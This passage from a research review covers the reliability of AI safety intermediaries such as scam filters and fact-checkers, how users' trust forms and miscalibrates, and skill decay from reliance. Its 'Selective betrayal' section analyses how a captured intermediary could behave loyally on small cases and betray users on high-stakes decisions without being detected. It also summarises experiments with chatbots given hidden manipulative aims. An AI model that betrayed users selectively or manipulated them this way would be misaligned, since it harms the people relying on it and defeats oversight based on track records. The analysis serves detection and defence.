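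How common the threat is depends on when people consult the intermediary. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests in which users of X asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether a post was true. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts with a clear verdict to be true and nearly half to be false, a share far above any of the thresholds here. People's suspicions are less accurate for phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords or money. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, found that only 12% of a random sample of user-reported emails were malicious. If missing a threat and raising a false alarm were equally bad, a warden with the error pattern above would not be worth using there. But Bono's experiment rewarded security analysts four times as much for catching a malicious email as for clearing a harmless one, and at that ratio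 the threshold is about 6%.

A warden's alarms are much more likely to be correct if people consult it only when they are suspicious than if it watches everything. But the people most at risk often suspect nothing and would never think to ask. Protecting them requires constant monitoring, where real threats are rarest and false alarms accumulate.

An intermediary that can only warn also cannot correct a mistaken doubt. Community Notes, the system through which X's users attach corrections to posts, shows notes that call a post misleading but never notes that confirm it. Wack and Warren found that contributors had nonetheless written 2,981 notes vouching for posts in their sample. The wardens could likewise raise an alarm or stay silent, but could not tell the user that the adviser seemed sound.

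Designers have a reason to accept too many false alarms, because people usually lose less trust in a system after a false alarm than after a miss, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*. Flagging more is sensible for a machine that checks pills, since a false alarm only makes the pharmacist look again. A false warning about a job offer or a new acquaintance does more harm, and the designer will probably never hear about it. But designers also have a reason to limit false alarms. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, describes a 2021 experiment in which a warning system's accuracy did more than its other features to make people heed it. Frequent false alarms may eventually lead users to ignore real ones.

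### Error rates of other AI warnings

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured people's decisions, as the warden study did, but also counted mistaken warnings. Its 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that was manipulative in 10 of its 28 turns, for example by flattering the user or talking up one brand. In one version, a cartoon dog barked whenever a separate model detected manipulation, and the user could dismiss the warning. With these warnings, compliance with the chatbot's steering fell from 71.7% to 53.7%. Half of the people without any protection chose a hotel that was both more expensive and worse rated, compared with 13% of those who got the warnings.

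Making people write a reply to each warning gave no clear benefit. Compliance in that group was 63.0%, not significantly different from compliance in the unprotected group or in the group that could dismiss the warnings. The warnings also didn't make people better at flagging manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, although they had a button for it. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

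The detector's labels matched the script 92% of the time when the researchers chose it, but only about 80% of the time in use. In the group with dismissable warnings, it missed 13% of the manipulative turns and flagged 23% of the ordinary ones. Nearly a third of its alarms were therefore false, even though more than a third of the turns were manipulative. If one turn in a hundred were manipulative, the same detector would produce about 26 false alarms for every real one. Every participant met a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how a day of false alarms about an honest one affects people.

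Warnings seem to protect people very well when the detector is perfect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each reply, and the researchers fed that choice directly to the warning system. People who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who didn't, a reduction of 78%. Even so, 40% of the messages sent by people who saw warnings showed no resistance, and these people were about as likely as the others to end up more confident in their view.

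A real intermediary won't get to read the manipulator's plan. When the team tried detecting tactics from the text alone, two team members agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). The disagreement between the two humans is the more serious problem, because it left the model no settled answer to learn. This study had no honest adviser either, so it didn't measure the harm false alarms do.

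Fact-checking has a milder form of the same difficulty. Wack and Warren cite earlier work in which an older version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of verdicts, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). An error rate for such a system is hard to interpret unless people can first agree on what counts as an error.

Where there is a right answer, a detector can usually trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse. Pi and colleagues simulated honest and malicious assistants in eight kinds of decision. Detectors that gave a yes-or-no verdict almost never flagged an honest assistant, but they missed 73% of the malicious ones. Asking for a score from 0 to 10 and setting the alarm threshold at 2 cut misses to 20%. A threshold that low would normally flag more honest assistants too. Detection worked best for financial decisions, perhaps because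 misleading claims about investments are easier to recognise than bad advice about a friendship.

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Korean phone calls in which a fraudster poses as a prosecutor, along with an equal number of excerpts in which a real police officer issues a summons. Three commercial models missed almost no scams, but on average 24% of all their verdicts were false alarms, which means they flagged nearly half of the genuine calls. These were older models, such as GPT-4o, and current ones may do much better. The best of the small models trained for the task misjudged about 2% of the scam calls and about 2% of the genuine ones. Another trained model had almost no false alarms but missed about half of the scams.

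The same team played a scam call to volunteers in three groups. When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 6.27 among people who had received a running forecast of what the scammer would say next, 6.00 among those who got a single warning at that point, and 5.23 among those who got no warning. The forecast thus raised suspicion only slightly more than the single warning did. Nobody in the experiment heard a genuine call, so we don't know how many people would have hung up on a real police officer.

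*User-Centric Phishing Detection* (Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar, 2026) proposes reducing false alarms by comparing each email with legitimate ones the user has received before. A notice that looks suspicious in general may be normal for someone who gets one every month. The method requires giving the intermediary much of the user's correspondence.

In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), unaided participants took 25.3% of phishing emails for legitimate ones and 11.2% of legitimate emails for phishing. Microsoft's agent for sorting reported emails, the subject of Bono's trial, catches about 80% of the malicious ones, and about 80% of its alarms are correct. Since 12% of the emails are malicious, this means it wrongly flags only about 3% of the harmless ones. The two sets of emails differ, but on these figures the agent misses nearly as many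 threats as unaided people do, and its main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms.

In a trial, Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to work with or without the agent, and planted errors in its verdicts to lower its accuracy to 80%. The analysis assumed that analysts would check only the emails the agent flagged, because the product normally closes the ones it considers harmless without showing them to anyone. Under that assumption, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 42% to 88%, while the share of threats caught did not change significantly. In a batch of 1,000 reported emails, about 119 would be malicious, and the agent would close about 24 of those without anyone seeing them.

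Showing those emails to the analysts would give only limited protection. In the experiment, analysts saw the emails along with the agent's verdict and a plausible reason for it. When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, these analysts missed it 46% of the time, while analysts who had no agent missed the same kind of email 17% of the time.

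## How people form trust in an intermediary and why it is hard to calibrate

Bono's analysts were professionals who could read each email themselves. Most users of AI intermediaries know less about the threats they face and often never learn whether the verdict was right. They therefore have to base much of their trust on something other than checked results.

### Performance, process and purpose

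Research on autopilots and factory controllers is the usual starting point for understanding trust in an intermediary. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They observe that trust takes the place of supervision where nobody can watch directly, as is the case for anyone whose phone screens their calls.

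In their account, three kinds of information support trust. *Performance* is what the system does, including its track record. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the task. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether they meant it to serve the user's goals. Someone might trust a scam filter because it caught last week's fake parcel notice (performance), because they have read that it checks callers against a bank's own list (process), or because they think Google has no reason to let fraudsters through (purpose).

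People also infer one basis for trust from another, taking a good record as a sign of sound methods and sound methods as a sign of good intentions. Drawing on research on close relationships and on workers adapting to new technology, Lee and See describe how trust typically begins with trial and error, moves on to some understanding, and ends in something like faith. Chatbot users can manage the trial and error, but understanding is harder to gain because hardly anyone can inspect a language model. Users mostly have the model's own account of its reasoning. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, warns that such an account may be incomplete or may misrepresent what produced the answer.

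In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described two mistakes people make with automation. *Misuse* is relying on it inappropriately, and *disuse* is rejecting it when it would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automatic controllers by rejecting them.

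Avoiding both takes more than the right amount of trust on average. Lee and See also call for *resolution*, meaning that trust varies as widely as the system's capability does, and *specificity*, meaning that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. A user with good specificity would give some weight to the absence of a scam warning during a stranger's call, but none during a call from a contact, because Google's Scam Detection doesn't cover calls from contacts.

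Purpose transfers less well to AI intermediaries than the other parts of this framework. The designers of an autopilot want the plane to land safely, so Lee and See could reasonably expect operators who knew the designers' intent to trust the machine to carry it out. If an assistant earns money from advertisers, knowing the designers' intent may be a reason to trust it less. Lee and See also report that trust based on an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on its reliability. This keeps users who are right about the motives from leaving a good system after one bad week, but it also makes users who are wrong about them slow to leave a captured system.

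### Trust from appearances

People who know little about an intermediary judge it by surface cues. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use a financial adviser whose design was more or less human-like. The more human the adviser seemed, the more people trusted its competence and goodwill, and the less risky they found its advice. Among people who knew a lot about finance, however, a human-like adviser raised the perceived risk. It lowered the perceived risk, by making the system seem more competent, among those who knew little and were least able to check the advice. The analysis relies on participants' own sense of how human the adviser was. People who like chatbots may rate them as both more human and more trustworthy, so some of the link may not come from the design.

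People also judge advisers by their fluency and confidence, which are often informative cues when the adviser is human. As Dykstra points out, people say "I don't know", hedge, and pass on problems they can't handle, and their colleagues learn to read these signals. AI systems sound about equally sure whether or not they have good grounds. Tone can also win trust without any change in accuracy. Lee and See cite research in which software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. An assistant that learned which phrasing each user prefers could appeal to both groups.

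A brand gives people a reason to trust a system they have never used. In 2026, criminals exploited trust in a brand by putting their own assistant on the genuine ChatGPT site. Lee and See compare this inherited trust to the trust people place in an engineer they have never met, which comes from the profession's training and regulation. AI products have much less institutional backing. Dykstra notes that a colleague who approves a change can be questioned and punished, whereas nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless someone has assigned that responsibility.

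People also rely on systems they say they don't trust. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and observation. One participant, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her in much bigger ways, such as leaving a religious cult. A medical student who had received an invented figure in investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Several of the researchers work at Google, and they recruited only daily users, so the study missed anyone who had quit after a bad error. Still, these cases show that a serious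 failure doesn't always reduce reliance, even when the user notices it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system only partly predicted how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.43, so stated willingness accounted for about 18% of the variation. People who said they relied on the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence.

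### Measuring appropriate reliance

A trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of whether people rely on a system at the right moments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, uses a stricter standard, under which people rely *appropriately* if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

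*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) turns this into two measures. A person judges a case alone, sees the AI's verdict, then gives a final answer. The measures exclude cases where the person's initial answer matched the AI's, since nobody can tell from them whether the person relied on the AI.

*Relative AI reliance* = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right

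*Relative self-reliance* = correct judgements kept ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong

The invented users below, Ana and Ben, each disagree with their scam checker about 50 messages. The checker is right about 40 of them.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| User wrong, AI right: user switches | 36 | 28 |
| User wrong, AI right: user keeps own answer | 4 | 12 |
| User right, AI wrong: user keeps own answer | 1 | 8 |
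| User right, AI wrong: user switches | 9 | 2 |
| Relative AI reliance | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% |
| Relative self-reliance | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Correct final answers | 37 of 50 | 36 of 50 |

Ana finishes slightly ahead, although she switches nine times in ten whether the advice is good or bad. She does well only because the checker is usually right. If someone captured the checker and made it wrong about 40 of the 50 messages, and both users kept their habits, Ana would get 13 right and Ben 39. Overall accuracy, which most people would look at first, does not show this difference while the checker is good.

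*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two measures by dividing the rate at which people accept correct advice by the rate at which they accept wrong advice. Ana's ratio is 90 ÷ 90, or 1, which means she can't tell correct advice from wrong advice. Ben's is 70 ÷ 20, or 3.5.

The ratio changes how one reads Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked about 200 people to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was correct on half of the reviews shown. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict accepted correct advice 29.6% of the time and kept their own correct answers 71.9% of the time. The researchers concluded that people under-relied on the AI but were good at recognising its mistakes. But these participants gave up the other 28.1% of their correct answers, so they switched almost as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right, for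 a ratio of 1.05. They kept most of their correct answers because they were reluctant to switch at all, rather than because they recognised the AI's mistakes. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, people accepted correct advice 38.9% of the time and gave up 30.6% of their correct answers, for a ratio of 1.27, which is better but still far from Ben's.

Both measures compare a person's initial judgement with their final one. A person whose filter screens everything first never makes that initial judgement, and may get worse at making it for lack of practice. These experiments therefore can't measure the most common kind of reliance on safety intermediaries.

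### Adopting wrong answers

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for errors people make by deferring to automated tools, such as following a wrong instruction or failing to act because the tool gave no alert. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that generative AI produces something broader, *cognitive surrender*, in which the user adopts the AI's answer instead of working one out. They contrast this with deliberately handing over a defined task, as when someone uses a calculator.

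Their three preregistered experiments involved 1,372 people and 9,593 individual answers. Participants solved seven puzzles designed to make a wrong answer come to mind first. In the best-known example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, while 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident rationale.

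People with access to a chatbot opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time. They got 71.0% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. They were also more confident than those working alone (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

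The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were mistakes people are already prone to make, so some of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. Participants gave no answer before consulting it, so these cases can't be separated out. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, and it includes the puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

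The second experiment is relevant to safety because scammers often hurry their victims. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people got 32.6% right without the chatbot. Those who used it at least twice got 71.3% right when it was accurate and 12.1% when it was faulty. These people chose to use the chatbot, so they aren't directly comparable with those who worked without it, but people in a hurry seem to have a lot to gain from a good intermediary and little defence against a bad one.

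Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles. Lee and See report a conflicting result from 1993, in which people with a more complacent attitude to automation caught 53.4% of its failures and less complacent people caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may also have raised people's trust in it. Neither result is a good reason to tell people simply to trust less.

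### Explanations, confidence displays and feedback

Explanations are the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for them is disappointing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were fairly priced or too expensive. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from a model that was correct for 75% of the cars in the pool. Some saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical details. Half of each group also got written explanations.

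Seeing the separate verdicts made people follow correct advice more often (74.7% compared with 69.8%), but it also made them reject wrong advice less often (35.8% compared with 41.9%). Explanations made people follow correct advice more often by a similar amount, but had no clear effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. Decisions improved a little, mainly because people agreed more with a model that was usually right.

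The researchers chose the cars so that the model was equally accurate whether its two verdicts agreed or not. People still took agreement as a sign that the advice was good, while disagreement made no difference to their decisions. Their habit was understandable, because agreement is often evidence of good advice in everyday life. But here the same model produced both verdicts, and an intermediary's owner could easily supply as many agreeing verdicts as it takes to persuade the user.

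The third experiment by Shaw and Nave had better results. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest, and also followed correct advice slightly more often, so their trust was better calibrated. The table compares this experiment with the others.

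| Experiment | Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Verdict only | 30% | 28% | 1.05 |
| | With highlighted words | 39% | 31% | 1.27 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Overall verdict only | 70% | 58% | 1.20 |
| | Separate verdicts added | 75% | 64% | 1.16 |
| Shaw and Nave | No reward or feedback | 88% | 80% | 1.10 |
| | Reward and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.60 |

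The ratios can be compared within an experiment but not between experiments, because only the hotel-review figures leave out cases in which the person already agreed with the AI. Even the people with rewards and feedback followed more than half of the wrong answers. Without the chatbot, they solved more of the puzzles than the other participants did (64.2%), but with a faulty one they solved 45.5%.

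Displaying a system's confidence could help if the system is less confident when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' review includes a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which ordinary explanations made reliance less appropriate, while explanations that varied with the AI's confidence made it more appropriate. But someone who controlled an intermediary could make it show high confidence whenever they wanted. Explanations have the same weakness. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a designer whose goals differ from the user's often has no interest in helping the user question the advice.

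*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that forcing people to reflect before they accept an answer can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, and that teaching people about AI has helped only some groups. In the travel-planning experiment described earlier, making users write a reply to each warning had no clear benefit.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to correct trust while people were using a chatbot. Their prototype estimates the user's trust from the answers they accept and the ratings they give, and the chatbot's trustworthiness from an observer's notes on its performance. If estimated trust exceeds estimated trustworthiness by more than a set threshold, the system steps in. The researchers observed corrections in six cases of over-trust, and they narrowed the gap in all six. Six cases from 15 sessions are very few, and the measured improvement is only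 as reliable as the estimate of trustworthiness. That estimate started from a general benchmark score, which may have little to do with the task at hand.

Too little reliance is also common. The used-car participants would have got about 75% right by accepting every verdict, but even the best group managed only 66.9%. When they overrode the model, they were wrong about twice as often as they were right. Mishra and colleagues also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review by Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), reports that people may accept fluent answers without checking them, or abandon an accurate system after one visible failure. Yet the daily chatbot users shrugged off serious errors. Perhaps people are more forgiving of a system that has already helped them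 a lot.

Some people are much better at judging when to trust AI advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. But when both systems gave the same wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10%.

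### What users see of an intermediary's errors

The puzzle solvers who learned to reject wrong advice had a reward and immediate feedback on every answer. Someone who relies on a safety intermediary also has a reason to be careful, since their own money or health may be at risk, but the feedback they get is patchy and biased.

Users tend to find out about false alarms, for example when the bank rings again or a friend asks why nobody answered. They may discover a miss months later or never, especially if the threat was a message that changed their opinion. Suppose that in a year a filter warns a user about 15 of 20 real threats and also gives 20 false warnings. The user eventually recognises 12 of the false warnings and one of the five misses. The other 8 false warnings look like successes, so the filter seems to have caught 23 of 24 threats, or 96%, when it actually caught 75%. About two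 thirds of its warnings also seem correct, but fewer than half are.

This user is badly overconfident but did not reason carelessly from what they saw. The same is true of the people who gave the experimental wardens high trust ratings before they knew which warnings had been wrong.

Hidden misses also change designers' incentives. The finding that people lose more trust after a miss than after a false alarm applies only to misses they discover. If most misses stay hidden, a company can gain users' trust by cutting false alarms, even if that lets more threats through.

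### What 300 clean cases can show

Suppose the user could somehow see every error, and the intermediary has handled 300 threats without a single one. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^300. The highest failure rate that still gives the record at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

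After 300 clean cases, a failure rate of about 1% is still compatible with the evidence. For long clean records, the highest compatible rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases.

These have to be threats, because letting a harmless message through is no evidence of how often the phone misses threats. If one message in a hundred is a threat and the phone screens ten messages a day, 300 threats take about eight years to arrive. The provider will have replaced the model many times by then, and each replacement makes the older evidence less relevant.

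Users could pool their records. A thousand people with 300 clean cases each, all on the same model, would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to about one in 100,000. They would still need a way to find the misses. The calculation also assumes that the next case will be like the earlier ones, and an intermediary that chooses when to fail breaks that assumption.

### Selective betrayal

Consider a captured intermediary that works perfectly well on parcel scams and hotel bookings and serves its captor only when the user is deciding something large, such as where to move a pension. Until then it produces the same record as a loyal one. Bayes' rule says how much the record should change the user's mind:

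odds of capture after the record = odds before × P(record if captured) ÷ P(record if loyal)

If both kinds of intermediary are equally likely to produce the record, the last two terms cancel. A user who initially saw a 2% chance of capture should keep that estimate after 300 or even 300,000 clean everyday cases.

Capture would be easier to rule out if the betrayals were random. A captured system that betrayed its user in a random 1% of cases would complete 300 cases without a betrayal only about 5% of the time, while a flawless loyal system always would. After 300 clean cases, the same 2% suspicion should therefore fall to about 0.1%. Selective betrayal is so hard to detect because the captor can choose when it happens.

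A good record could even count slightly against an intermediary's loyalty. Suppose a loyal intermediary misses one everyday threat in 200, while a captor who wants to be trusted pays for a better model that misses one in 1,000. The loyal system has a 22% chance of catching 300 threats in a row, and the captured one has a 74% chance. After seeing such a record, a user who had put the chance of capture at 2% should raise it to about 6%. It is a guess that captors would run better systems, and an honest company competing for customers also has reasons to invest in quality.

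Software engineers have known a version of this problem since the 1980s. Dykstra recalls Ken Thompson's demonstration that someone could hide a back door in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Reading the affected program's source code would not reveal the back door, because it came from the compiler, which people took for granted. More generally, Dykstra points out that attackers can plant unexpected behaviour exactly where inspection stops, which for an ordinary user is just beyond the everyday cases whose outcomes they can check.

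Reputation gives some protection that the Bayesian argument leaves out. Suppose a captor gains G from one betrayal, the betrayal is discovered with probability d, and discovery would cost the captor V in future business. Betrayal pays only if G is greater than d × V. A company with hundreds of millions of users has a very large V, so it would be reckless to cheat one of them over a hotel room in a way the press might discover. The protection is much weaker when d is close to zero, as with a slight and steady slant in political advice. It also fails when the captor is an outsider, who loses nothing if the company's customers leave.

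People usually start by trusting an intermediary with small decisions and hand over larger ones as its record grows. This is a sensible way to learn whether it is competent, but a captured intermediary that betrays its user selectively would pass every step until a decision was valuable enough to whoever controlled it. The user therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as who controls the system and who would profit from its failures, or the results of planted tests that it can't distinguish from real high-stakes decisions.

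## How reliance raises the cost of failure

Users who cannot tell a loyal intermediary from one that betrays selectively can still consider how much harm a failure would do. That harm tends to grow the longer they rely on the intermediary. Their skills fade when it does the work, they may take risks they used to avoid, and the experts and procedures that used to protect them may disappear.

### Skills that go unused

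The best-known evidence on skill decay comes from colonoscopy. Doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen while they work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The team compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI by the same 19 doctors. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

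These doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so it seems unlikely that they forgot how to spot adenomas in three months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that they may only have changed their habits. He also points to their workload, which could have left them tired or hurried and more likely to miss adenomas. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients.

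Another figure from the study supports the critics. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance, but if the AI helps at all, the rate should have gone up. Either something else about the second period lowered the rates both with and without the AI, or the doctors were searching less carefully even with the AI on. Advanced adenomas matter more to patients, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

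A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the improvement disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the trial makes a large lasting loss unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025)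 reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later work, though it followed only six doctors.

Pedersen and colleagues, whose team includes one of the Polish study's authors, suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may wear off once people get used to working alone. The Polish situation is more relevant to an intermediary that fails suddenly, because its users have no time to readjust. But the Polish doctors knew when the AI was off, whereas users whose intermediary has failed silently would not know to look harder.

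In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who put less effort into scanning each frame may put more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or misleading. In an accompanying reply, the Polish team agree that their study could only generate hypotheses, and cite research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

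Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a chatbot for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. These participants solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12. Because the chatbot helped weak participants reach that cut-off, this removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with a chatbot. A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, but was still statistically significant.

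In that experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. The groups had scored similarly at the start, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect who was in each group. The session lasted only about 15 minutes, so it more likely deprived people of practice and made working alone feel slow than eroded an old skill. Participants' pay also did not depend on correct answers, so they had less reason to persist than someone whose savings are at stake.

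Losing a skill does not always matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS, and does not count this as a loss of power over one's life. That seems right as long as GPS works. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver failed, and the ship ran aground after a day off course.

Skill at recognising scams can also become outdated even if the person forgets nothing. Someone who let a filter handle suspicious messages for five years might still look for the spelling mistakes fraudsters used to make, which AI has since removed.

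### Taking on more exposure

People who feel protected may behave less carefully, which researchers call *risk compensation*. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall, because drivers took more risks and extra pedestrian deaths cancelled out the lives saved inside cars. Later work disputed this. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used data on seat-belt use in each state and found that belts did reduce deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign of more careless driving. But when a Munich taxi company fitted some of its cabs with anti-lock brakes in the 1980s, the drivers of those cabs drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as the others.

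One possible reason for the difference is that better brakes let a driver do something attractive, such as take a corner faster, while a seat belt is useful only in a crash. Scam filters are like better brakes, because a person who trusts one can answer unknown callers, buy from unfamiliar shops and reply to strangers on dating sites, all of which have benefits.

Levees show how exposure can build up over decades. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood defences encourage people to build on low ground. Small floods then do less damage, but a flood that overtops the levee reaches many more houses. The United States also exempts owners behind levees that meet the government's standard from the federal requirement to buy flood insurance, so some go without it. How much levees increase construction is disputed, because towns also build them where people already want to live,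 and the growth might have happened anyway.

In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people using AI agents, good experiences made users less careful over time, and only 24% confirmed a security notice at the start. Warnings could also increase trust. One expert user said a warning had improved their overall sense of safety because they took it as the sign of a good system. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that checks a chatbot's answers and flags possible problems. Some participants read "No issues detected" as an assurance that an answer was correct or safe. This is the reliance on silence described earlier, except that the tool displays a message when it finds no problem.

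Both findings are about how careful people are in each encounter, whereas the levee argument is about how many encounters they have. People with good filters will probably have more encounters, but the driving research is a reason not to assume how many more.

### Alternatives that disappear

A user who loses an intermediary can in principle ask a friend, call an expert or look things up, but heavy users may find these alternatives difficult. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten heavy users in South Korea who gave up language models for four working days and kept a diary. Several found it socially uncomfortable to ask people for help. One feared being called a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily search for. Another normally went from ChatGPT to Grok for a second view instead of consulting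 a person. Participants found web searches laborious, and some dropped tasks or postponed them until the study ended. One said she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

Participants could still use the alternatives, though, and two found human help better than the chatbot's. The researchers had also selected people who scored high on a dependency questionnaire, and four days is too short to show how well they would adapt. The study is better evidence that returning to older methods is unpleasant at first than that it is impossible.

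Sharma and colleagues looked for dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. According to The Decoder, about one in 2,500 showed severe reliance and dependency. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 40,000 such conversations daily. Some of these users asked whether to shower or eat first, worried about message limits, and dismissed therapy or family as no help. A substantial minority seemed to have no working support from other people. Many may have turned to Claude because their support had already collapsed, so the study cannot show that Claude caused the collapse. Sharma and a coauthor, McCain, were both at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and an AI model classified the conversations.

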